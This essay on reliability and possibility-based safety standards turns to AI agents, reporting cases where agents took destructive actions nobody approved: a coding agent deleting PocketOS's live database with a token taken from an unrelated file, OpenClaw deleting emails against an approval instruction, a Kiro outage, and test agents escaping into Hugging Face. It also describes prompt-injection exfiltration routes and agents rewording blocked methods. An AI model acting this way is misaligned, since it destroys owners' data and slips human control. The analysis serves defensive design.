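After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer must watch it run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of lasting another billion. Someone who already had strong reasons to trust the program could need fewer hours, but would have to justify those reasons.

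Butler and Finelli calculate how long testers would have to wait to see a failure. Their example is a flight computer that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. With one copy being tested, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it would still take an average of 114 years, and they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Testers also repair the faults they find, so a program can improve during testing. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after one repair and on less than 0.08% after six. They extended the trend and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about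 a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures to be confident that it hasn't.

IEC 61508, the standard for industrial protection systems, has this problem too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

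The difficulty depends on the target, though. Testers can support a limit of one failure in a thousand uses with 3,000 trials without a failure, which may take an afternoon. They can also reach very strict targets if a program acts rarely and runs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the same one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli add that fast control systems don't have this advantage.

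Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their original argument after about twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, and point out that cheaper computers now allow far more simulated testing. But simulation raises other doubts, such as whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct.

Simulation helps even less with human mistakes. Engineers can run a program through a billion simulated landings, but a simulated clerk makes only the mistakes its programmer thought of. The premise is therefore often stronger for misuse by people than for the software failures these researchers studied.

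A more serious objection is that a probability may be low even if nobody can show it. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, even before their makers had enough operating data to prove it. The hospital's clerks may likewise be safe, but without evidence the hospital isn't entitled to dismiss the danger, much as Manheim concluded about claims of safety.

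Somebody then has to decide what to do without the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could set a less strict requirement for some systems early in their working life. This would be an open political decision about acceptable risk, and engineers would not have to claim more than their tests had shown. A hospital can't easily justify a less strict requirement when a second copy of the records would cost very little.

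### The probability that a design is perfect

An engineer who changes the software so that clerks "cannot" erase the records also makes a claim that may be false, because the new code may contain a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to assign a probability to such a claim. They call a component "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it, even if it has other faults, such as a misspelled message.

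The idea came from the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main part, A, ran about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in a thousand demands. The backup, B, was a much simpler hard-wired system. Either could shut the reactor down.

Engineers can't assume that two programs fail independently, since a hard demand that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether B is perfect, which doesn't change from one demand to the next. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so the probability that it fails on a demand is at most

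pA × pB.

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The bound is conservative because an imperfect B would still handle most demands correctly.

An assessor doesn't know either number exactly, and errors in the two estimates may be linked. Suppose she thinks pA and pB are either 0.0001 and 0.001 or 0.0019 and 0.019, with equal probability. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is about 1.8 in 100,000, nearly twice the 1 in 100,000 she would get by multiplying the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address the same dependence for "quasi-perfect" backups in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

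Perfection connects the two standards because repeated use raises the chance of failure only when a safeguard is imperfect. A safeguard that fails on average once in a million commands has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million commands, and a chance of more than 99.99% in ten million. If a safeguard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that it ever fails is at most 1%, no matter how many commands the clerks type. An engineer can therefore prefer a design meant to rule out a mistake over one that makes it rare, even if she isn't certain that her design is perfect.

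Evidence for perfection also differs from evidence for a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is meant to avoid and remove faults, so it supports a claim that no fault remains but doesn't directly support a claim that the program fails, say, once in 100,000 hours. They think standards that link recommended methods to particular failure rates confuse the two claims.

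However, it is hard to say where a figure such as 1% should come from. Assessors would need to know how often apparently perfect designs turn out to be flawed, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a supposedly proven property is later found to be false. The required confidence can also be very high. They report that Sizewell B's whole protection system was allowed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. If A failed once in a thousand demands, then under the formula assessors would need 99.99% confidence that B was perfect.

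Such confidence is plausible only for very simple designs. A hospital could reasonably be that confident in a physical switch that prevents anyone from writing to a backup disk, but not in a large program that decides which clerk may do what. Even with the switch, the hospital has to specify what it wants to rule out, because blocking commands doesn't protect the disk from fire. The idea therefore fits a reading of "possible" that covers only what the interface permits, not everything that could physically happen.

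### An attacker does not choose at random

Estimates from past use assume people aren't trying to cause the loss. Suppose typing one particular eight-letter word into the hospital's search box erases the records. There are about 209 billion combinations of eight letters. If a million people a day each typed one at random, somebody would type the dangerous word about once every 570 years. But an attacker who reads the program's code can type it on the first day.

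An attacker can also switch to another method after the hospital removes the most likely one. The benefit may therefore be much smaller than in accident prevention, where an engineer who removes the cause of 80% of accidents can expect about 80% fewer, as long as the other causes stay the same. This is why the possibility standard is more persuasive in security.

Defenders can also misjudge attackers' aims by relying on past attacks. Before September 2001, US airlines taught their crews to cooperate with hijackers, because most earlier hijackers had wanted to land and negotiate. The policy was appropriate for those hijackers, but it helped the men who intended to crash the aircraft.

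Tests of AI have a related problem. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, distinguishes reliability under familiar conditions from robustness under new ones. In the comments below it, the researcher gives the example of a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fails in cold rain. He adds that, despite years of work, nobody has made a language model that users can't "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions. Attackers look for unfamiliar conditions, so a high score on ordinary requests may be little evidence of how a model will respond to them.

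Even so, security engineers don't try to make every successful attack impossible. Banks protect payments with secret keys that someone could guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. The first guess could still be right, so the system fails the possibility standard if we count every input the interface accepts. Hardly anyone would call this a defect. Engineers can rely on probability here because the bank chooses the key at random, so an attacker who has to guess can do no better than chance.

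Attackers also have limited time and money, and many systems don't interest them. A village library's catalogue might contain the same flaw as the hospital's database for thirty years without anyone exploiting it. The hospital is a more attractive target because criminals can demand payment to restore its records. A standard for such a system should therefore cover more than what ordinary users might foreseeably do. It should include any action the interface permits that an attacker could find and carry out with a realistic amount of time and money.

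### When a possible loss is a defect

If all four premises are true of the command that erases the records, they could also be true of one that deletes the canteen menu. Some clerk will eventually delete the menu by mistake despite the training, the hospital can't show that this is improbable, and a prankster might look for the command. But someone can retype the menu in five minutes. Because the premises don't mention severity, they imply that the two commands are equally defective.

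The argument can allow for this by counting only grave or irreversible losses. But it still doesn't rank the hazards, so a hospital that can't afford to remove them all has the same problem as a team using STPA. It needs at least rough estimates of severity and probability.

The argument also leaves out the benefits of a system. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might often be safer than existing practice because human surgeons make many mistakes and can't attempt some operations. Suppose surgeons lose five patients in every hundred during a difficult operation, and a robot would lose three. Both fail the possibility standard, so a hospital would have to compare the probabilities to find a reason to choose the robot, which would save two more patients in every hundred.

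Removing a function can create other dangers. If nobody at the hospital can delete anything, a test result that a clerk filed under the wrong patient may stay there, and a doctor may prescribe a drug because of it. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people. One of the exits was locked, reportedly to prevent theft. Someone who lists stolen goods as the only loss would see an unlocked exit as a defect and miss the far worse defect of a locked one, which can lead to deaths in a fire.

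Engineers can often keep the function and prevent the loss. The hospital's software could hide a deleted record for thirty days before erasing it, while a separate system keeps a copy that clerks cannot reach. Clerks could still correct wrong entries, but a single mistaken command would no longer destroy a record. The claim still holds as a rule for designers, who should look for such a change whenever a foreseeable mistake could cause a grave loss.

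### Guards that people remove

Operators may bring back an unsafe use that a designer removed on paper. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied how often this happens in German factories. They asked about a thousand safety specialists for estimates and had about 200 machines with disabled guards examined in detail. According to a summary by three members of the team, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the specialists estimated that 14% of protective devices were permanently out of action and another 23% temporarily so.

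Workers often had practical reasons for disabling guards. Lüken and colleagues found that many did so while setting up a machine or clearing a fault, partly because the guard kept them from seeing the work. Some machines could not run in certain modes unless someone disabled the guard. Disabling guards also let people work faster, and their superiors often tolerated it. Operators rated the added danger considerably lower than inspectors did.

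KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) points out that people disable guards on a large scale even on recent machines, often because the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe way to adjust the machine or deal with faults.

It is hard to tell whether things have improved since 2006. In DGUV's later survey, 57% of respondents thought that fewer machines were affected than ten years earlier, and the overall estimate of 27% is lower than the earlier 37%. But the earlier study covered metalworking companies, and the later survey's figure for wood and metal companies was 40%. The units also differ, because the later survey counted machines and the table in Lüken and colleagues' summary counts protective devices, although an announcement on DGUV's website applies the 37% to machines. A machine with five guards counts as affected if workers disable just one, so the figures for machines and devices aren't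 directly comparable.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news report on the later survey, reports an estimated 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from disabled safeguards, some of them fatal.

These findings contradict the assumption that fitting a guard makes unsafe use impossible. They also show a weakness in the reading based only on what the interface permits. Disabling a guard is tampering, so on that reading a machine passes even if workers routinely run it unguarded. The foreseeable-use reading gives a better result because manufacturers can hardly say they didn't expect the tampering. In DGUV's survey, 21% of respondents had seen manufacturers' own employees disable safeguards during installation or servicing. Some said the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine came with the substitute part needed to bypass the switch.

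How often people disable a guard depends on its type. In the same survey, 45% of respondents said people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls, which get in the way less.

A guard that offers less protection while in use can therefore prevent more injuries overall. Suppose a heavy door prevents every injury while it is in place, but workers disable it 45% of the time. A light barrier prevents 90% of injuries while it is in place and is out of use 5% of the time. If the danger is the same at all times, the door prevents 55% of injuries and the barrier about 86%. Both machines fail the possibility standard, because a worker could still lose a hand at either. To see that the barrier is the better choice, the factory needs to estimate how people will behave.

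### The dispute over worst-case thinking

Sociologists and lawyers have had a similar argument about disasters. Clarke (2005), in *Worst Cases*, defends starting from consequences, for example by asking what would happen if terrorists took over several airliners. He objects to the common view that worrying about improbable events is irrational. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* argues that large disasters don't provide enough of a pattern for ordinary statistics to work well.

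In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke describes worst-case thinking as a way to balance thinking based on probability, and his article says worst-case thinking should take likelihood into account. His position is therefore milder than the possibility standard, which treats a loss that happens once in a million years the same as one that happens every week.

In *Precautionary culture and the rise of possibilistic risk assessment*, Furedi (2009) objects to the shift from asking what is probable to asking what is possible. He thinks a society's response to uncertainty depends partly on how confident it feels about its future, so a focus on worst cases may reflect its mood more than the dangers it faces. In a passage quoted in the blog post *cry wolf* (2015), he calls the result "the devaluation of knowledge and the enthronement of ignorance". The blogger admits to often using worst cases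 to persuade managers to pay for crisis plans and drills, but came to think such plans should be based on actual and probable threats.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong rule against taking risks gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 2001 attacks because people drove to avoid the more vivid danger of flying.

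Sunstein also argues that people tend to neglect probability when an outcome frightens them. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Engineers who discuss only the worst case may make the same mistake and spend nearly as much on a remote danger as on an almost certain one.

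Clarke is more persuasive about how to find hazards. Someone who begins with a list of likely accidents may never consider an event that has no precedent, and can't estimate the probability of something that isn't on the list. Furedi and Sunstein are more persuasive about what to do once the hazards are listed. Almost any activity has a terrible worst case, and a hospital that prepared for all of them would have no money left for patients.

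They may disagree less about the hospital's records than about airport security or new technologies. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs. A second copy of the records is cheap, and losing the only one could harm thousands of patients, so the hospital can decide to make the copy without knowing how often a clerk will type the wrong command.

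## What counts as unsafe use of an AI agent

The hospital's software accepts a fixed list of commands, so an engineer can check which of them could destroy records. An AI agent accepts any text, so it has far more possible inputs. A press with two palm buttons has only four combinations of pressed and released, but a twenty-word message from a thousand-word vocabulary can take 10^60 forms. Most of these are nonsense, but the model will still respond to them.

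Engineers can check a deterministic program by examining what it does in each of its possible states. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method fails for agents built on language models, partly because a small change in the wording of an input can produce a very different output. The paper also cites a proof that, except in trivial cases, nobody can guarantee that a model will never produce forbidden text. Forbidden text is hard to rule out because it can be written in cipher. A filter that blocks the word "delete" will miss "efmfuf", which is "delete" with each letter moved one place along the alphabet.

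An engineer can get a shorter list by counting the actions an agent can take instead of the texts it can receive. If a mail agent's tools can only read, label and draft messages, no text it receives should make it send one. Listing actions helps less with a coding agent, because one of its tools usually runs any command a programmer could type.

An agent's purpose is also open-ended. People buy a power press to shape metal, but they may ask the same agent to book a flight and tidy a database. The narrowest of the four readings, which counts only intended uses, therefore excludes much less for an agent than for a press.

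### Three sources of unsafe use

The person who instructs an agent can use it unsafely on purpose, for instance by asking it to write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. They can also do so by mistake, for instance by writing "Sam" when the address book lists two people with that name. Engineers know similar cases from other machines, and call the first kind misuse and the second use error.

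An outsider can also start an unsafe use of an agent, through prompt injection or by taking over the agent in some other way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, became popular in January 2026. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident monitor, describes a flaw that let malicious websites take control of people's agents, as well as malicious add-ons that stole users' information. Neither attack requires physical access to the computer, whereas a stranger would have to enter the workshop to do anything similar to a press.

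The third source is the agent itself, which takes a harmful action that nobody asked for as a step towards something else. Agents can do this on a large scale because they operate other systems as users, logging in and sending commands as a person would. The agent's mistake looks like a customer's use error to the company that runs one of those systems, but it is a failure inside the customer's own system to the customer who deployed the agent.

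Bellay and colleagues describe how such a failure can happen even if the model at first rejects the action. An agent reads its own earlier output as part of its next input. If a policy forbids the quickest way to finish a task, the agent may reject that method, describe it in different words, and later accept it. The agent isn't trying to cause harm, but like an attacker it may look for another way when the first is blocked. How often people make a mistake is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will make it.

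The sources can overlap. If a stranger's email remarks that old files are taking up space and the agent deletes some, it is hard to say whether the stranger or the agent started the deletion. The owner may also have contributed by asking the agent to "deal with" the message.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest description in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

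The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

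To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command with the token to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It erased the volume that held the live customer data, and the backups were lost too because, according to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume.

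Most of these steps would have looked ordinary on their own, since coding tools routinely read files and send commands to cloud providers. Bellay and colleagues warn of "mosaic actions", in which steps that seem harmless separately combine into something a policy forbids.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

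The agent had written rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed several and said it had broken them. One was never to guess. Another prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the second rule, read literally, didn't cover it. In its explanation, the agent extended the rule, reasoning that deleting a database is far worse than anything the rule mentions. A person would probably read the rule the same way, but a list of forbidden commands can include only those its writer thought of.

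The text that Crane calls a confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the mistake. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to treat the details with skepticism, since some came from the chatbot. Bellay and colleagues also list agents' false reports about their own actions as a weakness.

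Railway has confirmed that the deletion happened. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The evidence for the agent's task, its rules and how it came to delete the volume is Crane's account and the agent's own text.

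Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. A narrower token might not have helped much. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, one limited to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live volume. Abdelwahab describes these tokens as limited by where they work, and mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

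The other disagreement is about the backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Crane confirmed the recovery that Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full" and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have commented. ABC News had asked both companies for a statement.

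The losses were therefore a weekend of disruption and a lot of emergency work. The data could easily have been lost too, since Crane could not have known that another copy existed.

### PocketOS under the four readings

If we count every physically possible use, the arrangement at PocketOS was unsafe, but so is any database whose owner knows the password.

It is also unsafe if we count whatever the interface permits, because the agent didn't have to tamper with anything. The agent read a file it had access to and sent a command that Railway accepted. But Railway had two interfaces to the same disk. When a customer deleted a volume on the website's dashboard, Railway emailed a link for restoring it and waited 48 hours before erasing anything. When a volume was deleted through the API, Railway erased it immediately. So an engineer who inspected only the dashboard could have called volume deletion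 safe.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. A mistaken command still deletes the volume, but the data is lost only if nobody notices within 48 hours. A rental company would notice that its bookings were missing within the hour, but someone who deletes an archive that people consult once a year might not find out until long after the delay ends.

Before the accident, Railway had good evidence that something like it would happen. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer described trying to fix a conflict between two volumes on 13 April and deleting the wrong one, which held live data. The customer had used the same API command that PocketOS's agent would use eleven days later. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". Railway had also published an article about its undo feature, *How We Oops-Proofed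 Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, in which Abdelwahab blames accidental deletions on tools and says they are not "a skill issue". The sample code in that article still deletes a volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay.

Railway only had to expect that sooner or later some person or program would send a valid deletion command for the wrong disk. It didn't have to predict that an agent would take a domain token from an unrelated file to solve a problem with a staging credential, and probably nobody there did. The accident was harder for PocketOS to foresee, if Crane is right that nothing warned the company what the token could do.

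The intended-use reading is difficult to apply because, as with the kitchen knife, the verdict depends on how we describe the use. But a cook chooses each movement of the knife, so we can at least ask which movements the cook intends. Someone who gives a task to an agent specifies a result and leaves the agent to choose the steps. PocketOS intended the agent to work on the staging environment and didn't intend the deletion, but the deletion was a step the agent took in doing that work. If the intended use includes whatever steps the agent selects, PocketOS's use was unsafe even on the narrowest reading. If it includes only steps the user would have approved, no agent can ever be unsafe in its intended use, because each harmful step falls outside the definition.

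### Four boundaries around one deletion

Each of the four companies could draw the system boundary around the part it controls. The table lists what each could have changed beforehand.

| Boundary | What the company could have changed | What the change would have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The model (Anthropic) | Train the model to ask before it deletes anything | A deletion becomes less likely but remains possible |
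| The coding tool (Cursor) | Hold destructive commands until a person approves them; keep the agent out of files unrelated to its task | The agent can't delete the volume alone, provided the tool recognises the command |
| The cloud provider (Railway) | Delay every deletion; offer tokens that work for only one kind of action | A mistaken command, from a person or a program, no longer destroys data at once |
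| The customer (PocketOS) | Keep tokens where the agent can't read them; store another copy of the database elsewhere | The agent has no means of deleting the volume, or its deletion destroys only one copy |

The hazard existed because PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, Cursor's agent could read the file and send commands, and Railway acted on the agent's command immediately. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented what happened that Friday, so each company could accurately say that another might have stopped it.

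The possibility standard doesn't settle which company should have acted, because Railway, Cursor and the model all fail it. In the worst surroundings we can imagine, a valid Railway command destroys a customer's data, and some Cursor customer has left a token in a file. Somebody will also connect the model to something fragile, which is the problem with judging components that Snover's hard disk illustrates. To choose among the companies, we need to know which change is easiest to make and protects the most people. Railway's was a strong candidate. It added a delay within about four days, and this protects every customer from mistakes by both agents and tired engineers. Who must pay for the damage is a separate, legal question.

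Crane comes to a similar view. His post criticises Railway's design more severely than Cursor's, and he argues that a vendor's written instructions to its model can't be the only protection, because they are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a reply to a text message. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, goes further. It says its own software used to warn programmers that all data would be lost, then erase the database if they typed "y". Prisma now thinks that better warnings won't solve the problem and that the software should make it impossible to start the catastrophic action. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is promoting a product with this feature, but engineers ranked warnings low among safety measures long before agents existed.

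Abdelwahab blames the customer's agent more than Crane does, but he draws much the same practical conclusion. He thinks a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going, though he gives no figures for this. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April did ask for help, but the data was already gone.

### An inbox and a cloud outage

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI models behave as people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw to her main email account and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent then deleted more than 200 emails. Yue's commands from her phone failed to stop it, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes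 Meta Researcher’s Emails* (2026) quotes her describing the experience as "like I was defusing a bomb".

The suspected cause is a process called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session exceeds the limit, the surrounding program compresses the earlier text and may lose an instruction in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue thought her main inbox might have been large enough to trigger this. She had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be "proactive" but wasn't sure whether she had missed one, so the cause remains uncertain. If it was compaction, her instruction was a safeguard that the system could lose when the workload grew.

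Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a smaller, less important inbox, where it did well. The trial was sensible, but it couldn't reveal a fault that appears only when there is too much text. Testing a car only on a dry indoor track, as in the earlier example, has the same weakness. More weeks with the small inbox would have made Yue more confident without testing how the agent handled more text.

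Yue called the accident "a rookie mistake". Fortune (2026) reported that speakers had debated the case on the main stage at Mobile World Congress, and asked what hope other people have if a director at Meta can't manage an agent. Her expertise makes it hard to believe that more training for users would prevent such accidents. Her case is less troubling than PocketOS's in one respect, because she knew that the agent could delete emails and wanted it to do so once she had approved its suggestions. At PocketOS, nobody had a reason to give the agent that power.

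The third case is a dispute over whether an AI agent was to blame. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an interruption that affected a tool customers use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

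Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or without one. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. A spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

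Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but objected that no person had made this one. The two explanations are compatible. Bellay and colleagues distinguish active errors, such as a pilot's mistake in flight, from latent ones, such as a mechanic's mistake that has no effect until certain conditions arise. If both explanations of the outage are right, the engineer's excessive permissions were the latent error and Kiro's deletion was the active one.

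Amazon's defence is weaker than it may sound. If anyone with that role could delete the environment, using any tool, then the role itself was dangerous. Under the possibility standard, this defence amounts to admitting a defect in the system. Amazon seems to have fixed the system too, since TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the company has introduced "numerous safeguards". Whether agents trigger such latent errors more often than people do is a question about frequency. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do, but this would be more persuasive if it had published its review of the outage.

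The Kiro case also complicates the lesson from the other two. At PocketOS and in Yue's inbox, the restriction that failed was a written instruction to the model. At Amazon, it was a technical limit on access, a kind of control engineers usually prefer, and someone had misconfigured it.

### Khlaaf's defined operating domains

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident" and that talk of rogue machines helps OpenAI escape responsibility.

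Railway's chief executive used the same word when he called the agent at PocketOS a "rogue customer AI". The word suggests that the system was sound and the agent escaped its control. An engineer would first ask what the system allowed, and whether anyone had specified what it should allow.

Khlaaf (2023) proposed a way to specify this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. The domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm, so its makers have to say which roads and weather they designed it for. Khlaaf wants the developers and users of AI systems to describe a similar domain and then search for hazards within it.

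Her description has five categories: the field in which people will use the system, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (such as training data or a connection to other software), the protected groups the system might treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. The assessors go through every category, even where they see no danger at first, and grade each hazard by severity and probability. If PocketOS had done this, it would have listed the live database among the assets. When considering connections to other software, it would have had to ask what the agent could reach with the credentials on that machine.

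Khlaaf also separates safety from doing what people want. AI researchers often call a model safe if it follows human intentions and values. She regards this as an ordinary requirement, like requiring a self-driving car to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply when it changes lanes. For a coding agent, the ordinary requirement might be to repair the staging environment, and the safety requirement would be never to destroy data that customers depend on. The distinction is useful because an agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still injure someone else.

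Khlaaf argues that each intended use needs a separate assessment, even when the same model serves all of them. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. She considers the risks of a general model intractable without a defined domain, because it has too many applications to examine. She was writing in March 2023, mainly about models that produce text and images. Tools that let a model act on other systems make the problem larger.

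A general-purpose agent would take a lot of work to assess. Khlaaf lists 17 fields, from journalism to defence, and seven assets. An assessor who only paired each field with each asset would have 119 combinations before considering who uses the agent or which tools it has. Each time the agent gained a tool, the assessor would also have to revisit the combinations it affects. A developer could avoid most of this work by offering the agent for only a few uses, or by leaving each customer to assess its own use. Leaving it to customers gives the work to companies like PocketOS, which didn't know what its own token could do.

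Defining a domain also doesn't keep an agent inside it. The agent's tools and permissions have to match the definition. If PocketOS had written "staging environment only" in a document, the agent would still have found the token, and the document would have been just one more instruction. The method also doesn't show how to estimate probabilities. Khlaaf grades risks partly by likelihood, but she admits that nobody yet knows how to determine it for failures in systems that learn their behaviour from data.

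A developer could also abuse the idea by defining the domain so narrowly that every accident happens outside it, then blaming the customer. Khlaaf's method partly guards against this, because assessors must consider who will actually use the system and how they will access it. An honest description of a coding agent's domain would therefore have to mention that programmers leave tokens in files.

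A company that wants an agent to answer email, repair code and manage cloud storage would need three assessments and probably three sets of credentials. It would lose the convenience of having one agent trace a customer's complaint to a faulty line of code and then to the server that runs it. This freedom to move between systems is much of what people pay for, and PocketOS's agent used it when it went from a staging credential to the live data.

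## Removing an agent's dangerous options or measuring how often it fails

A company that wants one agent to handle email, code and cloud storage can take away some of the agent's powers so that certain harmful actions become impossible. This applies the possibility standard to a few grave losses. The company can also apply a probabilistic standard by leaving the powers in place, measuring how often the agent does harm, and trying to lower that rate.

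### Three abilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that let a stranger steal data if one agent has them all. The agent can read private data, read text that strangers can write, and send data out. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The email agent that follows instructions in a stranger's enquiry and forwards its owner's messages has all three abilities.

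Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft. An agent that can't open private messages has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads only its owner's notes never reads the stranger's instruction. An agent that can't send data out may still act on the instruction, but the stranger receives nothing.

Developers can easily overlook ways for an agent to send data, because it can do so without an email tool. If an agent can load a picture from any web address, it can write a password into the address, and whoever runs that website can read the password in their records. Even so, Willison thinks the ability to send data is usually the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this reason. Willison likes it because no AI model decides which requests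 to allow, so an attacker can't get a request through by tricking a model. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect people against a determined attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a similar rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
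- C: it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Like a railway interlocking, the rule prohibits a combination but allows each part of it separately. In Meta's example, an email assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without access to any sensitive data, or writing only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

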